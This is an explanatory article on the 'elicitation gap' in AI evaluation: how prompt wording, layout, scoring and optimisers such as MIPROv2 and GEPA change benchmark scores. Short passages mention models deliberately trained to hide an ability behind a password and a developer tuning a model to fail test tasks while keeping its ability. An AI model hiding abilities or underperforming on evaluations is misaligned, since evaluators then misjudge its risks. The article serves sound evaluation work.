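# The elicitation gap in AI evaluation: how much a model's score depends on prompt tuning

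## What the elicitation gap is

The elicitation gap is the difference between an AI model's score with a basic prompt and its score on the same tasks after a stated amount of work to bring out its abilities. A prompt is the text given to a model. A basic prompt states the task plainly, with no examples or instructions on how to reason, and nobody revises it after seeing the results. The work to bring out a model's abilities is called elicitation. It happens after the model's training and can include rewriting the prompt, adding tools, allowing more computing or training the model further. The gap matters to anyone who treats a test score as a fixed property of the model, such as a hospital choosing an assistant or a government institute judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

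### What a test score measures

In most tests of language models, called benchmarks, an evaluator puts each task from a fixed set into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and marks the answer by some rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. It depends on the model, the tasks and how the evaluator prompts the model.

In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI divides the choices that affect a score into two groups. "Benchmark setup" includes the prompt and the marking method, and "model access" includes which company's servers the evaluator calls. Evaluators have so many choices at each stage that any two scores are hard to compare. Public leaderboards typically test every model with a single fixed prompt, which makes this problem easy to miss. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), other ways of prompting changed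 the rankings on five of the seven benchmarks.

A model's score can depend as much on how its answers are scored as on how the questions are asked. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared tests that estimate how often a model gives unsafe answers. For 8 of the 13 models, changing the scorer moved the estimate more than changing the test questions did. A measurement of the elicitation gap therefore has to use the same scorer throughout, or part of the measured gap will come from the scorer.

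### One question, three ways of asking

An arithmetic puzzle shows the effect of changing a prompt. A juggler has 16 balls. Half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The model has to work out how many blue golf balls there are, and the correct answer is four. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reprints the puzzle as an evaluator would give it to a model.

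A basic prompt gives the model the question and a cue to answer. A second version adds the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the cue, and the model then writes out that half of 16 is 8 before it halves again. A third version puts a few other questions before the puzzle, each with a solution that can be a bare answer or include the reasoning. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out that worked examples also clarify the task for a base model (one that has learned only to continue text), which may not be able to infer it from a short prompt.

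The added sentence comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which compared these prompts on two sets of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith and GSM8K. It used text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered at the time.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
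| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The jumps are large because this model rarely worked through a problem unless prompted to. Many current models reason before answering by default, so the same sentence is unlikely to add 60 points today.

### Definition

Let S(e) be the model's score after elicitation effort e, and S(basic) its score with the basic prompt. The elicitation gap is

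G(e) = S(e) − S(basic)

Both scores use the same model, tasks and marking rule. When the scores are percentages, the gap is in percentage points. For text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, adding one sentence to the prompt gives a gap of 61.0 points, and including eight examples with reasoning gives a gap of 75.3 points.

The gap can be negative. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, adding the step-by-step sentence to the prompt lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. Published gaps are nearly always positive, partly because people who tune prompts discard the ones that lower the score.

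Both terms need a full description, as another result from Kojima and colleagues makes plain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the plain prompt scored 12.7% with one closing cue for the answer and 54.3% with another. The step-by-step prompt scored 54.8% and 52.3% with the corresponding cues. The gap is thus 42.1 points or −2.0 points, depending on a phrase that few readers of a results table would think to ask about. (Guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% probably reflects answers in the wrong form more than wrong beliefs.)

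The letter e stands for the effort spent on elicitation, measured in people's hours, prompts tried, model calls and money. A gap means little without it, because a 5-point gap could mean that the model can score hardly any higher or that the team stopped after one afternoon. Choosing among ready-made prompts also counts as effort. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* compares three ways to score a task that comes with several prompt templates: use the first template, average over all of them, or keep the best result. Keeping the best result requires a small search over the templates.

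The baseline score can also depend on prompting effort. In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that the raw version of GPT-4 needed some prompting with examples before it would act as an agent at all. METR (2024) spent a day or two on that prompting and noted that more work would probably have raised the baseline score and narrowed the measured gap, though the extra work would also have counted as elicitation.

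Few published evaluations give enough detail for a reader to recover e. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits its elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. They audited papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, and only 2.2% of abstracts did. This setting is usually much easier to report than the history of a prompt.

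### Four levels of performance

Discussions of "what a model can do" tend to run together four quantities:

- what typical users get, meaning how well ordinary people do on the task with the model's help;
- the basic-prompt score, S(basic);
- the tuned score, S(e), which the model gets after a person or a program has revised the prompt to raise its score on practice tasks;
- the ceiling, which is the best score the model could reach under a stated kind of elicitation, such as changes of wording alone.

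Evaluators can measure the basic-prompt score and the tuned score in an afternoon with only the model and the tasks, but they need to test with users to learn how well the model performs for them.

Nobody observes the ceiling directly. A tuned score shows that the model can do at least that well, give or take chance, but not how much better it would do with a better prompt. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, notes that people have repeatedly found unsuspected abilities in models, sometimes long after release. Its experiments avoid this problem by training models to hide an ability behind a password, so the researchers know in advance what there is to find. No one knows this about an ordinary model. The ceiling also moves if the stated kind of elicitation includes methods that do not exist yet. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation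 bound risk?* raises this problem for models whose weights are public, since better training or software may arrive after the developer has finished testing.

Even if most people do not tune their prompts, there is no good reason to assume that the basic-prompt score reflects the results they get. A basic prompt includes everything the task requires, while real requests often leave things out. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports that more than half of 5,000 queries to a commercial AI assistant lacked critical information, and that the models tested asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of such cases. People who leave out the patient's age or the software version may well get results below S(basic). Others may get results above it, because they can ask again, notice a silly answer or supply their own knowledge. Studies of real users are needed to determine which effect is larger,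 and the answer may differ between tasks.

### Two opposite errors

A tuned score can overstate the performance ordinary people get. Suppose a vendor wants a model to extract drug doses from clinic notes. It tries 300 wordings with a prompt optimiser, a program that proposes, scores and selects prompts automatically, and then advertises the best result. A nurse who types a request into a chat window may get worse results unless the vendor builds the winning prompt into the product. The advertised score may also be too high for the winning prompt itself, since a long search can fit the quirks of the tasks used for tuning. Evaluators guard against this by testing the prompt on held-out tasks, which nobody looks at during tuning.

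A model's score with a basic prompt can understate what a determined person could get from it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives this as the institute's main reason for elicitation, since without it testers may badly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could accomplish. Such users differ in technical ability, subject knowledge and the computing they can afford, so no single score represents what an attacker could achieve.

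METR gives three reasons for not testing a model as it comes. Someone who steals or downloads a model can retrain it. Even where theft is not a concern, it is hard to put an upper limit on what many people might achieve with clever prompting and tooling. And an outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of its underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this harder to do.

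The second error also occurs outside security. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a made-up but typical case in which clinical researchers test a small, cheap model with no examples, no reasoning mode and no web search, then conclude in their abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract cannot tell that the researchers used such a limited model and setup.

More elicitation can still leave a score too high or too low. METR's 2024 procedure has evaluators correct failures that look easy to fix, or count those runs as successes. METR's *Resources* acknowledges that the result may be too high if evaluators mistake a real limitation for a trivial one, and too low if a fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure.

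### Kinds of elicitation

To elicit a model's abilities, evaluators can change the wording of the prompt or the examples in it. They can also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, usually through a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. They can raise the inference budget, which is the amount of text, attempts or computing the model may use on one task. A simple way to use a larger budget is to generate several answers and pick the best. Evaluators can also train the model further, which changes the model itself.

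Together, these kinds of improvement can add up to a large gain, which research cited by the AI Security Institute equates to using five to twenty times more training compute. Evaluators often combine them. METR, for example, gave a GPT-4 agent better prompts, tools and extra computing, and its success rate rose by 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. A combined figure like this doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

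What follows is mainly about the wording of the prompt and any examples in it. Anyone who can type to a model can change the wording, whereas the other kinds of elicitation require software, money or access to the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Wording is also the part of a test that people most easily take for granted.

### History of the term

Researchers worked on elicitation before they called it that. Kojima and colleagues (2022) wrote of "untapped" abilities that a simple prompt could extract. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) described "post-training enhancements", which they sorted into tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, solution selection and data generation. They compared these by converting each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the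 same effect.

The term "elicitation gap" became common in AI testing largely through the evaluation guides that METR published in March 2024. In its example protocol, METR (2024) gives advice on estimating capabilities "given the potential for elicitation gaps", and suggests adjusting a measured score for what, say, *n* months of further effort might add. The gap here is the difference between the measured score and the higher score that later work could reach. METR's practical test was whether another team could quickly and predictably do better. METR had not yet run a full evaluation under these rules, and called its elicitation recommendations reasoned guesses.

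Other writers have used similar terms for different gaps. In 2024 Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, wrote of an "evals gap". Gringras and Salahshoor explain this as the difference between what a model can demonstrate and what it demonstrates to a naive tester. Nobody can measure that gap in full, because it extends from the basic-prompt score to the model's ceiling, whereas G(e) is the difference between two scores that someone has obtained. Gringras and Salahshoor's own term, "publication elicitation gap", means the difference between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reader will take it to be about.

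In December 2025, members of an international network of government AI institutes met industry representatives in San Diego to look for common practices in automated testing (NIST, 2026). On 30 January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released its own draft guidance for public comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network's guidance, published in July 2026, builds on that draft but uses the term "capability elicitation" rather than NIST's "performance optimisation".

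The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* defines capability elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, to measure them at a level relevant to the evaluation's purpose. It adds that this need not be the upper limit. METR wanted to know what a model could do with plausible further work, because it was concerned about catastrophic harm from AI systems that can carry out a whole harmful task on their own. Under the network's definition, an evaluator who wants to know how a customer-service model performs in ordinary use is also doing elicitation, and doing it properly if the test conditions match that use. Whatever the purpose, evaluators should score all models the same way, but they may vary the prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

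## Choosing the basic prompt to measure from

The size of an elicitation gap depends as much on the model's score with the basic prompt as on its score with the tuned one. An evaluator can state the same task plainly in hundreds of ways, and models often score differently on them. None of these wordings is the natural choice for the basic prompt, so whoever measures the gap has to pick one or summarize the scores from many.

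### Small changes of layout and wording

The best-known evidence comes from models that are now old. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the capital letters, spacing, punctuation and option numbering in prompts for 53 classification tasks, while keeping the instructions and solved examples the same. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, the best layout on one task scored 76 points higher than the worst. But with ten random layouts per task, the median difference between best and worst was 7.5 points.

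In one case, deleting the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so the choice of layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout about 14% of the time.

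Rewording the instructions has similar effects. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, most of them with well over a hundred paraphrases each. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. In prompts that asked for a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average score of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

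### How much of the difference comes from marking

Both of these studies relied largely on automatic scoring that can mark a right answer wrong. In log-likelihood scoring, the evaluator counts the option, or option letter, to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without having the model write a reply. In exact matching, a program searches the model's written reply for the expected answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this can require a rigid ending such as "The answer is:". A new layout can therefore lower the score by changing how the model phrases its answer, even if the answer stays the same.

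*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on seven models and six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. The researchers scored the results twice, first by the usual automatic rules and then with another language model as judge, which compared each written answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of the four open models also varied much less between prompts. Their average correlation, which is 1 when every prompt gives the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

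This comparison changed more than the marking, since under log-likelihood scoring a model doesn't write out an answer. Although the averages were steady, the verdicts on some questions changed with the prompt. Human markers checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. All 12 prompts led to the same verdict on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

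Grading problems also explain some of the largest differences in recent work. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) put the same questions into five formats. The average difference between the best and worst format was 76 points for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. When the prompt asked for JSON, a structured data format, Phi-4 usually put a code marker in front of its answer. The grading program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and the score fell to 0.7%. A customer whose software needs clean JSON would be right to count these replies as failures, but they are poor evidence of what the model knows.

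Better marking shrinks the differences between prompts but doesn't remove them. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) gave four open models 500 ARC-Challenge questions. The models averaged 58% with a prompt that allowed only the answer, and 89% with one that allowed a few short steps of reasoning and asked for the answer on a separate last line. A different marking program put the averages at 73% and 92%, reducing the gap from 31 points to 19.

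In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters to separate the solved examples in a prompt, changing nothing else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the best and worst characters differed by 16 to 29 points for four open models and by 46 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On ARC-Challenge, the open models' scores varied by only 2 to 10 points. Su and colleagues did not regrade the answers with a judge, so unreadable replies may account for part of the MMLU result. But the models also seem to have had trouble reading the prompts, since adding a line that named the separator raised Llama-3.1-70B's average score on CommonsenseQA from 52% to 78%.

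GPT-4o scored 78.6% with the best separator, 69.3% on average and 33.0% with the worst. If an evaluator treats the best separator as the tuned prompt, the elicitation gap is about 9 percentage points measured from the average score and 46 measured from the worst.

Some prompt changes affect a model's answers more than others. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) measured how often models from four open families gave their most common answer to a question as the prompt varied. On questions with a correct answer, the models did so 94% of the time when the instructions were paraphrased, 87% when the layout changed and 49% when the options changed order. Kamal and colleagues do not make clear whether they matched answers by content or by letter after reordering the options. If they matched them by letter, the 49% figure is too low.

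Stronger models appear to be less affected by rewording. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly the same clinical judgements under four rewordings, with agreement of about 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while weaker open models often changed their judgements. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats sensitivity to prompts as an unsolved problem, though part of the evidence it reviews comes from models as old as Llama-2.

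An evaluator should therefore read a sample of the replies to both prompts before trusting the difference between their scores, because the same scorer can still mis-score more of the replies to one prompt than to the other. A language model can score the replies, but its judgments also depend on its own prompt. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, tried 100 prompts for a judge that assessed the quality of four models' replies, and the ranking of the models changed with 36% of them. Checking an answer against a known solution is easier, and Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results from two different judges.

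### Small averages, large effects on single questions

A model may get almost the same score with two prompts but answer different questions correctly. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, 100 times each, with four prompts. The first was the benchmark's standard prompt, which tells the model to begin its answer with "The correct answer is". The second left out this formatting instruction. The other two opened with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

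The researchers asked each question 100 times and counted it as correct by three standards, which required the model to be right every time, at least 90 times or at least 51 times. Removing the formatting instruction lowered the score by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o-mini under the strictest standard, but made no significant difference under the 51-times standard. The instruction seems to have made the answers more consistent, or easier to mark, without changing how many questions the models usually got right.

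"Please" and "I order you" gave similar averages. Only one of six comparisons between them was significant, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 6.6 points higher with "please" by the majority standard. On single questions, though, GPT-4o's success rate differed by as much as 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other. These are the largest differences among 198 questions, so chance probably exaggerates them, but chance alone would not produce differences that large over 100 trials. Meincke and colleagues could not explain why one prompt worked better on a given question.

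A change of prompt can therefore cause large gains on some questions and large losses on others even when the gap on the whole benchmark is near zero. This matters to anyone who plans to use the model for one narrow task.

### Estimating scores over many prompts

An evaluator can avoid depending on one wording by testing many, but the number of runs grows quickly. Testing 100 prompts on 500 questions takes 50,000 runs. PromptEval, a method from Polo and colleagues, estimates the scores of all 100 prompts from a small share of those runs.

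1. The evaluator fixes a pool of prompts and a set of J questions. Let Y(i, j) be 1 if the model answers question j correctly with prompt i, and 0 if it does not. The score of prompt i is the average of Y(i, j) over all J questions.

2. A program spreads the available runs evenly. It repeatedly takes a prompt with the fewest runs so far and pairs it with a question it has not yet had, again choosing one with the fewest runs. With 1,000 runs, each of the 100 prompts gets 10 questions and each of the 500 questions gets two prompts.

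3. The evaluator fits a statistical model to the results. In its simplest form, each prompt has a number θ(i) for how well it works and each question has a number β(j) for how hard it is. The probability of a correct answer is

   P(Y(i, j) = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(i) − β(j))))

This formula comes from educational testing, where θ stands for a pupil's ability. It keeps a prompt from getting undue credit when the few questions it was tested on happened to be easy. More elaborate versions also use features of the prompt's text, so that results from one prompt help estimate the scores of similar ones.

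4. The fitted model fills in the missing runs. The estimated score of a prompt is the number of correct answers observed plus the sum of the predicted probabilities for the other questions, divided by J. If a prompt got 7 of its 10 questions right and the predictions for the remaining 490 add up to 310, its estimated score is 317 out of 500, or 63.4%.

5. The evaluator sorts the estimated scores. The middle one is the median, and the low and high ends show how much the choice of prompt matters.

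On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the spread of scores over 100 prompts using about as much compute as running two prompts in full. The median takes the fewest runs to estimate, and the extremes are harder. Polo and colleagues found fairly small differences between prompts for fifteen open models when they averaged over all MMLU subjects. But within a single subject, the best and worst prompts typically differed by about 10 points.

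Polo and colleagues suggest treating the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as the low end for someone who knows little about prompting. These interpretations hold only if the prompts in the pool resemble what such people would write. The prompts in their MMLU pool came from templates that vary features such as dashes and colons, so a confused or incomplete request from a real person may differ from all of them.

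### Four possible baselines

Using the benchmark's standard prompt as the baseline makes results comparable with published scores and prevents evaluators from writing a weak prompt to make the gap look large. BIG-bench and Stanford's HELM, two large collections of tests, have typically supplied one template per task. But the benchmark's designers may have tuned that template or included solved examples in it, and models may have been trained on it. The baseline then already includes some elicitation, so the measured gap is too small. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, the original prompts beat the estimated average score of the paraphrased prompts in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest of the four, the original prompts scored 21 points higher on average.

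A single plain prompt takes the least work, and a reader can see exactly what the model received. However, the score depends partly on luck, as the results on colons and separators show. An evaluator who writes three plain prompts and keeps the weakest will also report a larger gap. Writing the prompt down before the first run prevents this selection, though the prompt may still be an unlucky one.

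Taking the median score over many plain prompts removes most of the luck in choosing a single wording. A few wordings that the model or the marking program mishandles barely move a median, but they can pull an average down a long way. The evaluator can also report how widely the scores vary. This takes more runs, and the result depends on the pool of prompts, which may contain many near-copies of one wording or many awkward ones. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b scored 74% with its best paraphrase but averaged only 17%. When most of the pool fails like this, the median will also be low, and the gap will mainly reflect those failures. Using a program to write the pool seems to do little harm. Mizrahi and colleagues found that 10% to 16% of their automatic paraphrases were faulty, but removing these barely changed the model rankings.

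Prompts from real users are the natural baseline for measuring what tuning would add to ordinary use, but they are the hardest to obtain. Requests in a company's logs rarely match test questions or come with correct answers, so researchers may have to ask people to write prompts for the test tasks. The result then depends on who writes them. Nurses and programmers may phrase the same request quite differently, so results from one group may not hold for the other.

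For a general claim about how much tuning helps, the median score across many plain prompts is usually the best baseline. The evaluator should choose and publish the pool of prompts before scoring anything, and should also report the standard prompt's score so that readers can compare the result with earlier work. If the claim is about a particular product, prompts from its users are worth the extra effort to collect.

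### One tuned score, three gaps

Suppose a team tunes a prompt for multiple-choice chemistry questions, and the model scores 78% with that prompt on 200 held-out questions. The team then compares this score with three baselines (all the numbers here are invented).

| Baseline | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's standard prompt | 75% | 3 points |
| Median of 50 plain prompts | 70% | 8 points |
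| One plain prompt | 58% | 20 points |

The standard prompt includes five solved questions, which show the model how to reason and how to lay out its answer. The 3-point gap therefore measures only the improvement the team made on elicitation that someone else had already done. It is not evidence that prompting hardly matters for this model.

The single plain prompt asks the question and lists the options, but does not tell the model to reply with a letter. The team reads the replies and finds 22 in which the model wrote out the correct option in words and the marking program counted it as wrong. Correcting these raises the score from 58% to 69%. The team finds no such errors in the replies to the tuned prompt, so the gap falls from 20 points to 9, which means marking errors caused more than half of the original gap.

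## Tuning the prompt and recording the effort

After choosing a basic prompt, a team can start tuning it. The team divides the tasks and runs the prompt on some of them. It then reads the failures, revises the prompt and scores the new version, repeating these three steps until it has a reason to stop. People can revise the prompt by hand or use a prompt optimiser. The chemistry team from the last example illustrates the process, again with invented numbers.

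### Dividing the tasks

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the tasks into three sets:

- an exploratory set of about two to five tasks, for trying prompts by hand and seeing how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for revising prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30% of the tasks, for the final score alone.

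The evaluation set contains the held-out tasks. No task should belong to two sets, and evaluators should publish how they allocated the tasks. Questions that share a passage or a data table belong in the same set, or the team will have seen part of the held-out material.

The network's guidance adds that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more than the percentages, so a team with a very large benchmark doesn't need to tune on 70% of it. With only 40 tasks, holding out 25% leaves ten for the final score, so each one is worth 10 percentage points. With 10,000 tasks, a team could tune on 500 and hold out the rest. The chemistry team explores with 4 of its 800 questions, tunes on 596 and holds out 200.

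A team should split its tuning set into practice tasks, where it reads failures, and validation tasks, where it compares prompts. If it writes an instruction to fix ten particular failures and then scores the new prompt on the same ten questions, the instruction will look better than it is. The sizes of these splits vary widely. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, used 500 tasks for training, 500 for development and up to 2,000 for the final test. For GSM8K, *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* set aside 6,725 questions as a source of solved examples and only 100 for comparing prompts. The chemistry team uses 396 questions for practice and 200 for validation.

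### Tuning by hand

The AI Security Institute calls elicitation part science and part craft, and its checklist for researchers covers both. For the science, researchers establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do, run a small pilot study and keep test material out of the tuning. They also consider whether the practice tasks differ in kind from the test tasks. For the craft, they find and fix glaring failures, then try every prompting technique that might help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. The institute's researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones, which saves colleagues from repeating the failures.

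Most of the work is reading the model's replies. The network advises evaluators to look for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals, and to sort the failures into categories to see whether a revision eliminated a category. Evaluators should record each change, the reason for it, and what happened to the score. Score changes are much easier to interpret when evaluators change one thing at a time.

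The chemistry team runs each version of its prompt on 40 practice questions, reads the replies, and then scores that version on all 200 validation questions. Its log looks like this.

| Version | Change | Reason | Hours so far | Model calls so far | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain prompt | Starting point | 1 | 240 | 59% |
| 2 | Ask for a letter | Replies gave the option in words | 2 | 480 | 69% |
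| 3 | Ask for reasoning first | Slips in arithmetic | 4 | 720 | 76% |
| 4 | Remind the model to convert units | Answers wrong by a factor of 1,000 | 7 | 960 | 80% |
| 5 | Add three solved questions | Confusion between similar compounds | 11 | 1,200 | 79% |

Version 2 gains its 10 points only because the marking program can now read the replies. Version 5 took four hours and got two fewer questions right than version 4, so the team keeps version 4 and records version 5 as discarded. On the held-out questions, version 4 scores 78%. A small drop from the validation score is normal, since the version with the best validation score has usually had some luck.

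### Bootstrap few-shot with random search

A prompt optimiser automates this cycle. It needs a starting prompt, practice tasks and a rule for scoring answers, and it doesn't change the model's weights. DSPy, a widely used programming framework for language models, includes several optimisers. One of the simplest, bootstrap few-shot with random search, keeps the instructions fixed and searches for good solved examples to put in the prompt.

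1. The program takes a practice task and runs the model on it with the starting prompt.
2. If the answer scores above a threshold, the program saves the task, the model's reasoning and the answer as a solved example.
3. After many such runs, the program has a pool of examples, from which it draws random sets.
4. It puts each set into the prompt in turn, scores the result on the validation tasks and returns the set with the highest score.

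The threshold applies only to the final answer, so an example with faulty reasoning is accepted if its answer is right. On a question with four options, a model that guesses will be right about a quarter of the time. The model may also solve too few tasks to fill the pool. For two harder benchmarks, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had GPT-4o produce the solved examples for Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model. Evaluators who do this should report it, because the smaller model's elicitation gap then includes the effect of the larger model's help.

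*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* gave this optimiser at least 50 tasks per benchmark, let it put up to three examples in a prompt, and ran 16 trials, each testing one set of examples. With 100 validation tasks, 16 trials take 1,600 runs, plus the runs needed to collect the examples.

### MIPROv2

Unlike random search, MIPROv2 uses the results of earlier trials to guide later ones, and it also varies the instructions. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced the original version, MIPRO, which works as follows.

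1. The program collects several sets of solved examples in the way just described.
2. A language model, the proposer, writes several candidate instructions. It can draw on a summary of the data, a description of the program, some solved examples and earlier prompts with their scores.
3. The program picks one instruction and one set of examples, and scores the combination on a small random batch of tasks.
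4. A statistical model updates its estimate of which choices lead to high scores, and the program uses this estimate to pick the next combination.
5. Every few trials, the program scores the combination with the best average so far on the full set of tasks. At the end it returns the best of those it has scored in full.

Step 4 is Bayesian optimisation. The method that MIPRO uses, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, sorts past trials into a better group and the rest. For any combination x, let l(x) be its estimated probability in the better group and g(x) its estimated probability among the rest. The program favours combinations for which

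l(x) / g(x)

is high. An instruction that appears in half of the better trials and a tenth of the others has a ratio of 5, so it will come up more often. The estimates start out equal for all options, which keeps the program from abandoning an instruction it has hardly tried. Ten instructions and ten sets of examples make 100 combinations, and the program can find a good one without scoring them all.

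The search covers only the instructions the proposer wrote at the start, so a poor batch limits the result. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that their optimisers were bad at inferring a task's rules when the starting prompt left them out. Instructions mattered most on tasks with conditional rules that a few examples could not convey, while good examples mattered more on most other tasks.

MIPROv2 needs more data than random search. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* gave it at least 200 tasks and 13 trials, except on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where it had only 70 tasks to divide between practice and validation. The prompt it chose there for Llama 3.3 70B scored 8 points below the standard prompt on the test. With 35 validation tasks, each task changes the score by nearly 3 points, so MIPROv2 may have chosen that prompt by chance. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues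 allowed far more computing, equivalent to 20 to 50 full passes through the training tasks, or 10,000 to 25,000 runs with 500 tasks.

### GEPA

MIPRO's statistical model works from scores, which show that a prompt failed but not why. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) describes an optimiser in which a language model reads the failures, much as a person would.

1. The program splits the tuning tasks into feedback tasks, which it may read, and validation tasks, which it uses only to compare prompts. It scores the starting prompt on all the validation tasks.
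2. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch of feedback tasks. It saves the model's reasoning, the answers, the scores and any comments from the scorer, such as an error message.
3. A language model reads all this alongside the prompt, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The program runs the revised prompt on the same batch. If the average score improves, it scores the prompt on all the validation tasks and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it drops the prompt.
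5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The choice in step 2 matters more than it might seem. A program that always revises its best prompt tends to get stuck on one approach. GEPA first discards any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every validation task and better on at least one. It then counts f(k), the number of validation tasks on which prompt k has the highest score, ties included, and picks prompt k with probability

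f(k) / Σ f(j)

where the sum covers all the remaining prompts. If three prompts lead on 50, 30 and 20 tasks, GEPA revises them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A prompt with a poor average can therefore survive because it is the only one that works on certain hard questions, and later revisions can build on it.

The resulting prompts can be long. For one step of a question-answering system, GEPA started with a one-line instruction to produce a search query. It ended with detailed directions and examples for finding facts that the first search had missed.

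For the smaller of the two models tested, GEPA's budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 runs per benchmark. Most of these runs were used for validation, and GEPA found its best prompt after between 79 and 737 runs on practice tasks. A smaller validation set would save a lot of computing, but the choice of prompt would depend more on luck. GEPA also works best when the scorer returns an explanation with the score, such as a compiler's error messages when code fails.

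### Recording effort

Tuning effort has no single unit. A trial of random search may cover 100 tasks and a trial of MIPRO only a small batch, so 16 trials and 13 trials can involve very different amounts of work. The number of model calls per run can also vary. One run of the program that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built for HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from two articles, takes three model calls.

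A useful record therefore lists each kind of effort separately. Suppose a second team uses a prompt optimiser on the same model and chemistry questions, and both teams measure the gap from the median score of 50 plain prompts.

| | Tuned by hand | Tuned by optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| People's hours | 11 | 3 |
| Prompts tried | 5 | 60 |
| Calls to the tested model | 1,200 | 9,000 |
| Calls to other models | 0 | 70 |
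| Cost of all calls | $6 | $50 |
| Elicitation gap | 8 points | 11 points |

The second team found a larger gap, but it used more than seven times as many calls. To compare the teams at the same number of calls, the second team takes the best prompt it had after 1,200 calls and scores it on the held-out questions. If the gap at that point was 4 points, hand-tuning gained more per call, though the optimiser still gained more per hour of people's time.

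Calls to other models should have their own row because they can be the larger expense. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) describes a system at the software company EPAM that converts databases from one format to another. The 1,802 calls to models that judged the results cost more than twice as much as converting the files. The team also stores a hash of every prompt, a short code computed from its text, to tell similar versions apart.

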